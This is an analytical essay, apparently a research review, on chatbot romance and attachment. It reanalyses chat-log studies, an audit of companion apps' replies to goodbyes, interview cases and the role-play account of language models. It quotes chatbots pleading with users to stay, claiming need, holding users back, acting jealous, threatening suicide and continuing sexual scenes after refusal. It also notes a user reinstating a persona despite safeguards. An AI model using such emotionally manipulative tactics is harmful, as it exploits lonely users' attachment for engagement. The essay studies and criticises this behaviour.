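In the study, the chatbot was "7.4x more likely" to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user did. The number is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities.

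When a user wrote something like "I think I love you", the researchers checked whether the chatbot wrote anything romantic in the next three messages, which were usually a chatbot reply, another message from the user and a second reply. They compared the share of cases in which it did with a baseline, the chance of finding at least one romantic message among three drawn at random from everything the chatbots wrote.

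*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives message totals for each speaker in almost the same set of logs, so that baseline can be reconstructed. About 21.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages were romantic. The chance that at least one of three randomly chosen chatbot messages is romantic is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.215)³, or about 52 per cent.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Out of 100 random windows, 52 would contain romance and 48 would not, so the odds are a little over 1. Multiplying by 7.4 gives odds of about 8, so the chatbot's chance of being romantic rose from about 52 to 89 per cent. This is a large increase, but it makes romance about 1.7 times as likely, not 7.4 times.

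The second finding, that the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to imply it was sentient, is likewise smaller in percentage terms, a rise from about 56 to 83 per cent. It also overlaps with the first, because the codebook counts a chatbot that attributes an emotion to itself as implying sentience, and gives "I love you" as an example. A chatbot that returned a user's declaration of love would often receive both codes for the same statement.

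Another problem with the baseline is that it pools all the users. Five of the 19 received fewer than five romantic messages from their chatbot, so the comparison is partly between romances and conversations about physics. The logs do seem to divide this way. The researchers noticed that some users bonded with the chatbot as a friend over imaginary technologies while others had romances with it, and the odds that a user would express a delusion fell by more than half after a romantic message. In the middle of a romance, a chatbot might be as affectionate after "good morning" as after "I love you", and the ratio would still be high. On the other hand, romantic messages come in clusters, so treating them as independent probably makes the baseline too high and the ratio too low.

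With those reservations, mirroring is what we would expect if the model is role-playing. When a user writes a romantic line, the model continues the love scene. Training a model to please people would also lead it to mirror them. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Jared Moore, the study's first author, attributes the problem less to "the evil AI" than to a miscalibrated social calculus in systems that tend to defer to the user.

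Mirroring a user's affection does not rule out a relational goal, since a chatbot with the goal of keeping the user would do the same. Evidence that chatbots start romances with people who have shown no interest would be more informative.

### Romance and long conversations

Romantic messages from either side also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues conclude that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", though they write more cautiously in their abstract that romance could promote heavy use or result from it.

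Their calculation supports only the cautious version. They compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations, for example halfway through. At that point, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left and one of 400 has 200 left. The finding therefore shows only that romantic messages tend to occur in longer conversations. This would be true whether romance made the conversations longer or longer conversations gave romance time to develop, as persona drift predicts.

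Differences between users may also explain the link, since a lonely person may write both more messages and more affectionate ones. The regression did not limit its comparisons to conversations by the same user, so a single heavy user with a chatbot girlfriend could account for part of the result. A better test would take conversations that had reached the same length, some of which had just turned romantic, and see which went on longer.

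### Who starts

The published counts show what follows a romantic message, but not whether the user or the chatbot wrote the first one. The appendix briefly summarizes each person's logs, and in one summary the chatbot declares love first. A user who was writing a screenplay grew attached to a recurring character and had the chatbot play the part, then developed romantic feelings for the chatbot after it produced love letters.

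This is weaker evidence of a chatbot initiating attachment than it sounds. The user had already assigned the role, and may have asked for the letters as part of the script. The user's feelings then changed from affection for a character to affection for the chatbot. If the chatbot kept playing the character after that, it would be role-play capture.

Another user came for career advice. The conversations moved toward spirituality and romance, and the user eventually began planning a wedding with one of the characters the chatbot was playing. The summary doesn't make clear who first brought up romance. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has seen milder shifts of this kind in ordinary use. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) quotes the company's observation that longer counselling or coaching conversations "occasionally morph into companionship". This observation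 also leaves unclear whether the user or Claude starts the shift.

In a third case, after repeated sexual role-play, a user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted that message into one new conversation after another. A reader who saw only the chatbot's side of the later conversations might think the persona had returned by itself.

The chatbots wrote 45,086 romantic messages and the users wrote 24,678, although the chatbots sent only about 16 per cent more messages overall. The chatbots must therefore often have stayed romantic when the user's own message was not. They may have been persisting with romance, or their replies may have had more room for an endearment because chatbot replies are often long.

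Even a count of first messages would need care, because the researchers removed parts of the logs. ChatGPT lets users regenerate a reply or edit an earlier message, which splits the conversation into branches, and the researchers kept only one branch. If a user regenerated a reply until it was affectionate, the log would show only the affectionate reply, as if the chatbot had volunteered it. The researchers also removed hidden messages, which users do not see but which can influence replies. These could have included an instruction to act as the user's girlfriend.

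Mehta and colleagues asked a related question about delusions, again using logs from 19 users. Their statistical model estimates how much a delusional message raises the odds of further ones, from the same speaker or the other, and how quickly the effect fades. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect halved in less than one chatbot turn. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a weaker effect on its later messages, though it lasted longer, taking about two and a half turns to halve. These effects accumulated because the chatbot kept producing such messages. On average, the combined effect of its own earlier messages was more than four times that of the user's, measured in log-odds.

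If romance works the same way, what keeps it going may matter more than who starts it. The user might need to prompt it only occasionally, and the chatbot's own earlier replies would sustain it, as role-play capture predicts. But the analysis covered delusions, not romance, and it shows only that some messages help to predict others. The chatbot's replies would also resemble one another if both speakers stayed on the same subject for fifty messages.

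### The same conversations with other models

Replaying a conversation with a different model shows how much of the behaviour depends on the model. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) selected stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 of these users' logs in which the chatbot had shown a behaviour of interest. At each of the user's messages, they gave another model the original conversation up to that point and scored its reply. They then discarded the reply and continued with the original log. Every model therefore replied to the same romantic conversations, including any endearments the original chatbot had written.

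For the relational codes (romantic interest, friendship and unique connection), the original chatbots showed the behaviour in 67 per cent of their replies, compared with 11 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 27 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 53 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.20.

These rates should be compared with GPT-4o's rate of 36 per cent when the researchers reran it, not with the original 67 per cent. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but even an unchanged model would look better the second time, because the researchers had chosen stretches of conversation that contained the behaviour and replies vary by chance. The replay may also have lacked any memories or hidden instructions behind the original replies. GPT-5.4 still did much better than the rerun GPT-4o, the model many of these people were using when they came to harm, but Grok 4.20 did worse.

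Every model received the same user messages and the same story so far, so the differences between models must come from the models themselves. This matters for role-play capture because a transcript full of romance makes another romantic line more likely, yet some models usually don't write one. Size does not explain which models these are, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is smaller than Opus 4.7 and had half its rate.

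The replay also gives better evidence about the effect of length than the regression, because the researchers set the length before the model replied. When they gave GPT-5.4 an extra 100 messages from earlier in the same conversation, its relational rate rose by about 6 percentage points. This estimate adjusts for how often the original chatbot behaved this way in the earlier messages. The result fits persona drift, but length may not be the only cause, since the extra messages also gave the model more information about the user and the story.

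### What the companies have counted

None of this shows how common the behaviour is among ordinary users. The companies that run chatbots are in the best position to find out, because they can sample from all their traffic.

In an early study, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used automated analysis to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional engagement, and ran a randomised trial alongside (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*.

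Anthropic searched a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations with Claude for those that people had begun for emotional or psychological reasons. *Claude for Affective Use*, a summary of that study, gives the resulting shares. Anthropic's later study *Who's in Charge?* (2026), on conversations that may weaken users' autonomy, includes a category for users who treat the AI as an authority over them. Some of these users called it "Master" through more than 100 exchanges and deferred to it about their relationships and money, and one wrote, "I cannot live without you Master".

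| Study | What it counts | Whose behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | Conversations with cues of empathy, affection or support | The exchange as a whole | Absent from the vast majority; a few users produce a disproportionate share |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT | The user's | 0.15% of weekly users; 0.03% of messages |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Conversations seeking advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play | The user's | 2.9% of conversations; under 0.1% for romantic or sexual role-play |
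| *Who's in Charge?* | Conversations in which the user treats the AI as an authority | The user's | 539 conversations, sorted by the role given to the AI |
| Moore and colleagues | Messages in which the chatbot expresses romantic interest | The chatbot's | About 21.5% of chatbot messages, from 19 selected users |

The percentages are not comparable, because OpenAI reports shares of users and of messages, while Anthropic reports a share of conversations. OpenAI's share of users is five times its share of messages. If someone sends 100 messages in a week and one shows signs of attachment, that person counts fully toward the share of users, but only one of their 100 messages counts toward the share of messages. In Anthropic's figure, a romantic conversation of 5,000 messages has the same weight as a short exchange about spelling.

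Platformer calculated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users was 1.2 million people. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people.

OpenAI acknowledges that these estimates are fragile. If a classifier flags three messages in 10,000 for heightened attachment, but wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000, about a third of the flagged messages are errors. The company also warns that its figures may change substantially as its methods improve.

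The more serious limitation is that the companies' prevalence figures mostly describe what users did, not what the chatbots wrote. OpenAI came closest to measuring the latter when it estimated that, after an update to GPT-5, about 80 per cent fewer replies fell short of its rules on emotional reliance. But it did not give the starting rate, so the fall could have been from 50 per cent to 10 or from 5 per cent to 1. A reply could also fall short without seeking attachment, by failing to encourage real-world connection as OpenAI wants.

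OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the model's score for emotional reliance on a set of deliberately difficult conversations rose from 0.507 in August 2025 to 0.976 in October. A score of 1 would mean that every reply complied. The addendum cautions that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

The low figures from the companies and the high ones from the 19 users are therefore compatible. Anthropic's 2025 study excluded delusions and extreme patterns of use, which are what the 19 users' logs consist of. Romance could be very rare across all conversations and still fill the logs of the few people who talk to a chatbot for months.

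Moore and colleagues have released their labelling tool, so a company could run it on a random sample of its own users' conversations. If the company reported how often the chatbot's first romantic message came before the user's, and included regenerated replies and custom instructions, the results would help considerably to show whether the chatbot or the user usually starts romantic exchanges.

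## Studies of companion apps

The chat-log studies had no category for chatbots' pleas to stay. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp, looked for such pleas by saying goodbye to companion apps 1,200 times. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) explains why they chose that moment. Between 11 and 20 per cent of users, depending on the data set, say goodbye before leaving a companion chatbot, and after long conversations more than half do on some apps. A goodbye signals to the app that the user is about to leave, so an operator that earns money from engagement has a motive to interfere then.

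### 1,200 goodbyes

The team tested five commercial companion apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai) and Flourish, a mental health and wellness app. Each conversation started from a new account or a fresh chat, so nothing carried over from earlier ones. After the chatbot had answered four messages, the researchers sent a goodbye drawn at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, which offer many characters, they picked at random among popular ones. They collected 200 replies from each app. The team calls these exchanges "real farewells" but, although the replies came from live products, researchers sent the goodbyes, not ordinary users.

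Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics. The most common, in 34 per cent of the replies they judged manipulative, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). In 21 per cent, the chatbot claimed that the departure would hurt it ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), and in 20 per cent it pressed for an answer ("Why? Are you going somewhere?"). Some replies offered a reward for staying, such as a selfie the chatbot had supposedly taken that day (16 per cent). Others described holding the user back, for example by having a character grab the user's arm and say "No, you're not going" (13 per cent). In 3 per cent, the chatbot carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. A few replies used two tactics, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

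PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59 per cent, followed by Talkie (57), Replika (31), Character.AI (26.5) and Chai (13.5). Flourish produced none in 200 replies, though a true rate above about 1.5 per cent would very probably have produced at least one.

An earlier version of the paper put the overall rate of manipulative replies at 43 per cent, and a later one put it at 37.4. The lower figure appears to be the current one, since HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, which announced a talk by De Freitas in August 2026, has "over one-third". The five commercial apps gave 374 manipulative replies in 1,000, or 37.4 per cent. Without Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five, the total is 347 in 800, or 43.4 per cent. The earlier figure may therefore have been an average over four apps, though this is only an inference from the arithmetic. Neither figure includes Flourish.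 With it, the rate across all 1,200 goodbyes is 31 per cent.

Much of that total is fairly mild, such as "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might say. Claims of hurt or need are relationship-seeking behaviour on any definition. They made up about 79 of the 1,000 replies from commercial apps, and attempts to hold the user back made up about 50. That is still a lot after four exchanges with a stranger. The two coders agreed almost perfectly, which means they applied the same rules, but someone with a stricter definition of manipulation would get a lower total.

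The conversations lasted only four exchanges, which left little time for persona drift, and the accounts were new, so the model had no earlier romance to continue. The cause of these replies was therefore in place before the user arrived, whether in the operator's instructions, the character's description, the training or the model's general knowledge of how such scenes go.

### What the replies did to people

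The team counts the audit as one of its four experiments. For the other three, the researchers published their plans before collecting data (preregistration) and randomly assigned people to different replies.

In the first experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on OpenAI's GPT-4, then said goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines based on the audit. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read a goodbye and a reply from an imaginary app, then rated how much they would want to stop using it and to speak badly of it. The table combines the results of both experiments.

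| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to quit (0–100) | Wish to criticise the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| "One more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Holding the user back | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Claiming to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

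The widely quoted 14-fold rise comes from the second row, in which Jessie said there was one more thing to say before the user left. Users then sent an average of 3.60 messages, nearly 16 times the neutral figure, so the increase is a little over 14 times that figure. That amounts to three or four short messages, where most people would otherwise have sent none. "I need you" had the smallest effect of the five manipulative lines, but it still quadrupled the number of messages.

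The comparison with a neutral farewell favors all five manipulative lines, because "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation while they leave something to answer. A friendly question without pressure would probably also have drawn replies, but no group received one. The experiment shows that such lines delay people, but not how much of the delay is due to manipulation.

In the team's statistical analysis, anger helped to explain the extra messages for every tactic, and curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing". Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra messages. The claim of need made people less curious about what Jessie would say next. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye. In three quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving, and 43 per cent contained polite, softened replies, as if to spare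 the chatbot's feelings. Hostile replies, such as "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", were most common after the attempt to hold the user back (33 per cent) and the claim of need (21 per cent).

These conversations also suggest that a chatbot may plead with users because it is continuing a needy character already in the transcript. The researchers scripted only Jessie's first reply to the goodbye, which was needy, and GPT-4 apparently wrote the rest. In one conversation it asked, "Don't I matter to you at all?" and said that it feared being left alone again. The researchers had set Jessie up to talk like a popular companion app, which may also have contributed, but nobody had trained this chatbot to keep participants from leaving the experiment.

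In the remaining experiment, 1,160 people chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes before Jessie gave a neutral farewell or the "one more thing" line. The length of the chat made no difference to how well the line worked, so the line doesn't depend on a bond. The team did not test whether chat length affects the claim of need. "I need you" would probably have more force from a companion of six months than from a chatbot the user met 15 minutes ago.

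### Sixteen relationships

Chen and Hiniker studied relationships that had lasted from one month to two years. They recruited participants, aged 18 to 26 and from seven countries, on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, or by writing to people who had posted publicly about their companions. After an interview of about an hour, those who agreed to share logs searched their chats for excerpts that fit prompts such as "a bedtime conversation". Because the participants chose what to show, and one interview question asked about conflicts with the companion, the study can show the range of things companions do, but not how often they do them.

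The researchers sort the behaviour into three groups. The first, which they call manufacturing intimacy, covers escalating the relationship, agreeing with the user about nearly everything and pretending to live in the user's world. One man said his companion flirted with him before there was any romance. He had set up a scene in which the two slept in separate rooms, and the chatbot wrote that she climbed into his bed.

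The second group, fostering co-dependency, includes claims of need, promises of constant availability and a follow-up question at the end of nearly every reply. Some of this is harmless. A Replika companion told a woman who feared ending up alone that she would meet many people at college, and added "you have me". When she later said she would rather go out and talk to people, it agreed that she should and said it would be there whenever she needed it. Knox and colleagues recommend almost the same reply as good design.

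The third group, violating relational boundaries, covers possessiveness, unwanted sexual talk and picking fights. In one woman's role-play, the companion played a professor and she played a student trying to follow the lecture, but the companion kept bringing up the male student sitting next to her.

The woman whose Character.AI companion expressed resentment of her boyfriend is also in this group. She had been with the companion for six months to a year and was still with it when she spoke to the researchers. When she was in her boyfriend's city, she received notifications asking where she was. One also said, "I support you. What does he do for you?" and another said, "I could be better." She called this a "very masculine, protective response" and did not much like it.

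The companion went from reproaching the user to competing with her boyfriend, but jealous lovers in fiction do the same, so the change of tactics does not show that it had a goal. When she tried to placate it by calling the same man her "boy best friend", it became a little friendlier, which suggests that it was imitating a jealous lover and that the word "boyfriend" had cued the scene. A system guarding its place in her life would have had reason to object to the time she spent with him, whatever she called him. However, the new label might have misled it about how serious a rival he was.

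The Character.AI companion that threatened suicide when its user broke up with it seemed like a gentleman at first. The user, a 21-year-old woman, didn't know the book its character came from. The companion brought her imaginary earrings and shoes. In a scene at a playground, it told her that she was the most important person in its life and more or less proposed. Then it insulted her and complained about her dress. It also made ordinary scenes, such as making dinner, sexual, and when she told it to stop, it apologised and then started again. Within six months she had had enough and left it despite the threat. She told the researchers that she was scared to try another relationship with an AI.

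The character in the book had a mental illness, so the model may have been given a part that involved courtship, then control, then a threat. A reader of the book might have recognised the story, but this woman couldn't, and she kept responding to it as a relationship, which is why role-play capture fits the case so well. The character's written description would help show whether this happened, as would sending the same break-up message to other characters on Character.AI. If a cheerful character with no such background also threatened suicide, the book could not be the cause.

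### Design or imitation

Chen and Hiniker call what they found "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They define these as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that users act in the product's interests and against their own. This definition fits the effects in many of their cases. Their stronger claim, that the companions are "designed" to hold on to users, is about how the replies came to be written. Deceptive design was also one of the concepts guiding their analysis, which may have made it easier to see design in a clingy reply.

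Five of the 16 participants used general-purpose assistants rather than companion apps. Three used ChatGPT, one used DeepSeek, and one used both Claude and Gemini. Their chatbots behaved in some of the same ways as companion apps. The man whose companion climbed into his bed was using ChatGPT, and the DeepSeek companion insisted that it "truly existed". The operators of general-purpose assistants are unlikely to have scripted this behaviour, so it came either from the users' own set-ups or from something that assistants and companion apps share, such as training on human writing or on user approval.

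"Design" could refer to several things, most directly an operator's written instructions. Ani's are the clearest example. *xAI Ani System Prompt*, a reposted copy, tells the character to expect the user's undivided adoration and to shout expletives when jealous. Ani followed these instructions almost exactly when it swore at Carlos for being married. According to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*, the text came from an X user who posted it on 14 July 2025 and claimed it was Ani's. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* treats similar wording as xAI's own.

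One of the prompts that 404 Media found on Grok's website, for a conspiracy theorist persona, includes the line "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." Chen and Hiniker call this habit "endless coaxing", and it was the most serious complaint from the one participant who used Grok. When he told his companion that he felt better, it asked for more detail about how he was feeling. The instruction may not explain this, because it was for a different persona and other chatbots ask follow-up questions too. Running the same model with and without its instructions would show how much they contribute, but neither Chen and Hiniker nor De Freitas's team had the instructions of the apps they studied.

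On apps such as Character.AI, users who create a character write a description of it, often called a character card, which works much like a system prompt. The operator decides which cards to allow and promote, but may never have read a particular one. Some of the gap between PolyBuzz and Character.AI in the audit may therefore reflect which characters were popular on each. De Freitas's team could check this by comparing characters within one app. If a few possessive characters produced most of the manipulative replies, the cards are the main cause. They cannot be the only cause, because Replika had a rate of 31 per cent even though the team tested it with newly created profiles rather than popular characters.

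Training on engagement is harder to observe from outside, but two operators have described theirs. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain how Chai's chatbot worked at the time in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They trained a small second model on chat records to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot drafted four replies at each turn, and the software sent the one this model scored highest. In tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users, the best version raised the share still using the app after 30 days by about 30 per cent.

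How the training data was labelled matters for goodbyes. In the simplest version, every reply counted as engaging except the last one before the user stopped writing. A gracious farewell is almost always the last reply, so it would almost always be labelled unengaging, while "Wait, one more thing" would be labelled engaging if the user answered. A system trained on these labels could learn to discourage users from leaving even if nobody at the company had thought about goodbyes.

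Yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. The system that De Freitas's team tested in 2025 may have been quite different from the one in the paper. Another possible reason is that an operator that wants people to come back next month has less reason to favour replies that annoy them as they leave. In the paper, a version that predicted only whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 24 per cent but improved 30-day retention by only 12 per cent. When Irvine and colleagues also marked down replies that users asked to replace, conversations lengthened by only 17 per cent, but retention rose by 30 per cent.

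MiniMax, which makes Talkie, trains its role-play model M2-her on signals that include how long users stay engaged and when they ask for a different reply. The company regards session length as a good predictor of satisfaction. Its own test also checks whether the model's replies contain "hooks" that invite an answer. Until mid-2024, MiniMax judged new models mainly by user retention, time spent in the app and the number of turns users took. De Freitas's experiments give reason to doubt that longer sessions mean greater satisfaction, since people stayed longer with Jessie without enjoying it. The audit that found a rate of 57 per cent for Talkie may not have tested M2-her, but the company had been measuring engagement for years.

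The audit includes both operators known to have optimised for engagement. One ranks near the top of the commercial apps and the other at the bottom, so engagement training alone does not predict the rate. A fair test would compare one model before and after such training, with the same card and instructions, as researchers do in experiments that train models on user feedback.

The last possible cause is imitation of romantic fiction. Language models have learned from many scenes in which one lover tries to leave and the other pleads. Character.AI's jealous boyfriend and Jessie's improvised lines both read like such scenes, and the arm-grabbing reply in the audit follows the conventions of online role-play, where writers put actions between asterisks. One could test this explanation by giving a model with no engagement training a few lines of romantic chat and a goodbye, then counting how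 often it pleads. If it pleaded as often as the apps do, little would be left for the other causes to explain. If imitation is the cause, the model should also plead much less when the same goodbye ends a chemistry lesson.

The audit and the experiments provide some evidence that the chatbots' replies imitate love stories, where pleading is common whether or not it works. If an operator or a model had selected replies for their effect, "one more thing" should have been more common than "I need you", because it kept people more than twice as long and made them no keener to quit. In the audit, however, claims of need outnumbered offers of a reward by about 79 to 58. The evidence is modest, because people with a real attachment to a companion may respond more strongly to pleading than the paid strangers in the experiments did, and because an operator that looked only at the next few minutes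 would see a gain from all five lines.

Companies can choose what their chatbots imitate. Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned Chai's model on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies "bland and uninteresting". If the model picked up possessive lovers from those novels, it did so because the company wanted captivating characters. Message limits can also make imitated behaviour profitable. A woman who used the app BIMOBIMO said that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her when they argued, and that making up with him used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay. The model could have learned such quarrels from romance fiction, but the company set the message limit. If users close to the limit quarrelled with their chatbots more often than users who had paid for unlimited messages, that would strongly suggest that the company played a part in the quarrels.

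De Freitas does not assume that the companies planned these tactics. According to msg global's *Manipulative Tactics of AI Chatbots*, he thinks they may not always realise what their chatbots are doing. His team leaves open whether the tactics come from developers' prompts, optimisation or side effects of training. Repeating the audit would now help to show whether companies intend the tactics, because the results have been public since 2025 and a company can check its own app with a five-message script. If an app still answers more than half of goodbyes with a plea or a hook, its operator at least accepts that behaviour.

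## Role-play as an explanation, and tests with simulated users

Companion apps may plead with users because they imitate love stories, but nobody had given Bing a love story to imitate. Three months after Bing declared its love to Roose, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offered an explanation that covers both cases. In this account, a chatbot is always playing a character. The operator's opening text briefly describes the character, and the conversation then extends or overwrites that description. A user can therefore lead the model into a part its designers never intended, even by accident. The parts come from the novels, screenplays and other writing in the training data. Love triangles are common in that writing, so a chatbot given the right cues will play the rejected lover.

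Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser because it keeps many possible characters in play, each with some probability, instead of settling on one in advance. Every line of dialogue makes some of them less likely. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person chooses an object at the start and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Regenerating Bing's declaration of love many times would have been a similar test. If Bing had confessed to something different each time, the love would have begun only with the reply that the user happened to get.

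Their account draws on *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay distinguishes the simulator (the model) from the simulacra (the characters it produces). A character may have goals and make plans, but the model need not share them. The model would just as readily produce a character with the opposite goals, or have a character's plans fail if that suited the story. Characters can disappear when the scene changes. A reply to the forum post *llms cannot usefully be moral patients* rejects a reading of the essay that puts a hidden agent behind the characters. It quotes janus, who wanted a word for role-playing "minus the implication that someone is behind the mask".

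Shanahan and colleagues were describing models before post-training, and say it is unclear how far the role-play account holds afterwards. Marks and colleagues think it largely does, because post-training also works as evidence about the character the model is playing. Their main example is training a model to write insecure code, which can make it express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's program is probably malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more likely.

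### The odds of a lovelorn character

The role-play account is easier to test when stated as a calculation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) does this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Suppose only two characters are possible, the Assistant and a lovelorn character who adores the user. Before the conversation starts, the prior odds are the lovelorn character's probability divided by the Assistant's. Each turn then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the lovelorn character would produce that turn, given everything before it, divided by the probability that the Assistant would.

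odds after n turns = prior odds × ratio for turn 1 × … × ratio for turn n

If the lovelorn character starts with a probability of 1 per cent, its odds are 1 to 99. If each turn is three times as likely with that character as with the Assistant, five turns multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. The odds become 243 to 99, which is a probability of 243 ÷ (243 + 99), or 71 per cent.

| Turns | Odds of the lovelorn character | Probability |
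|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |
| 6 | 729 to 99 | 88% |

Every turn is equally strong evidence, but the probability barely changes at first, then rises by 50 percentage points between the third and fifth turns. A seemingly sudden declaration like Bing's therefore doesn't need a sudden cause.

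If the lovelorn character starts at 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it overtakes the Assistant only four turns later, on the ninth turn instead of the fifth. Weakening the evidence in each turn delays this more. With a ratio of 1.5 and the original 1 per cent, the lovelorn character overtakes the Assistant on the twelfth turn.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that had been through post-training. They gave it made-up chats in which the Assistant answered yes-or-no questions in character, for example as a narcissist, and then asked it another question. With more examples, up to 128, the chance of an in-character answer rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. The formula's predictions correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with results that they had not used to fit it.

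However, the evidence added up more slowly than in the table. N examples counted as only N^(1−α), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers fitted to the data. If α were 0.5, five turns would count as about 2.2, and the lovelorn character would reach only 11 per cent. It would need 18 turns to overtake the Assistant. The 71 per cent therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for any real chatbot, especially as nobody has measured the ratios for a romance.

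A paragraph of dialogue may also give a model more evidence about which character it is playing than a yes or no does. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured how improbable text in another character's voice was under a model's predictions. With an ordinary prompt, the opening words were much less probable than when the model had been prompted to play that character, but the gap shrank over the next several dozen tokens. The paper tentatively interprets this as a shift in the model's belief from the Assistant to the role. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar shift in a model's activations as statements by one persona accumulate.

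### Replies and refusals as evidence

In Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, the Assistant's earlier answers changed the model's next answer, even though the model had not written them. A chatbot's real replies enter the transcript in the same way.

In the example, the lovelorn character stands at 21 per cent after three turns. Suppose this character uses an endearment in 60 per cent of replies and the Assistant in 20 per cent. The next reply then has a 29 per cent chance of containing one. If it does, the lovelorn character rises to 45 per cent, and if it doesn't, the character falls to 12 per cent. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 21 per cent.

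So the model's own replies don't make romance more likely on average. They make conversations diverge. In some reruns a chance endearment sets off a romance, and in most the moment passes. For the average to rise, something has to favour the affectionate branch. A user does this by answering warmly, as the mirroring in real chat logs suggests, or by regenerating a reply until it is loving. Post-training could do it too, by making the model more affectionate than its own predictions warrant. (The calculation assumes a model that picks replies exactly in line with its probabilities, which is only roughly true of a finished product.)

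The AnthroBench test by Ibrahim and colleagues, as summarised by Singh and colleagues, provides some evidence that replies build on one another. When a chatbot behaved in a human-like way in one turn, it was more likely to do so in the next. For nine of the 14 behaviours tested, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn. This pattern would arise if earlier replies count as evidence of the role the chatbot is playing, but it would also arise if the conversation were becoming more personal.

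Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, controlled for this by sending the same message after conversations in which simulated users had confided to different degrees. The replies differed significantly in 119 of 832 comparisons (14 per cent), most often in whether the model accepted the user's account. After intimate disclosure followed by four turns of small talk, 30 of 38 differences were still detectable, at a median of 58 per cent of their original size.

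However, a remembered fact can change a model's reply in the same way as a change of character. In one conversation, a student told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and later mentioned needing to find a project's marking guide. The model advised what to do if the search set off another attack. A considerate teacher might have given the same advice, so showing that a reply depends on the conversation's history is not enough to establish role-play.

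The calculation also explains how a refusal can make matters worse. A message changes the probabilities according to how often it occurs in each kind of conversation, whatever the user intends by it. People rarely tell a search engine that they are happily married, but a married hero in a love story is almost bound to say so. Roose's refusal could therefore make a love story more probable, and a rejected lover's most likely next line is a plea. If his question about a rake was ten times as likely in a conversation with the Assistant as in one with the lovelorn character, it would cut that character's probability from 71 per cent to 20. Two more turns like the earlier ones would then bring it back to 69 per cent, much as Bing returned to love after giving its advice.

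Post-training should work against this because it teaches models to treat "stop" as an instruction, but it doesn't always succeed. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, users of companion chatbots described intimate scenes that continued after they had explicitly refused.

### What would count against role-play

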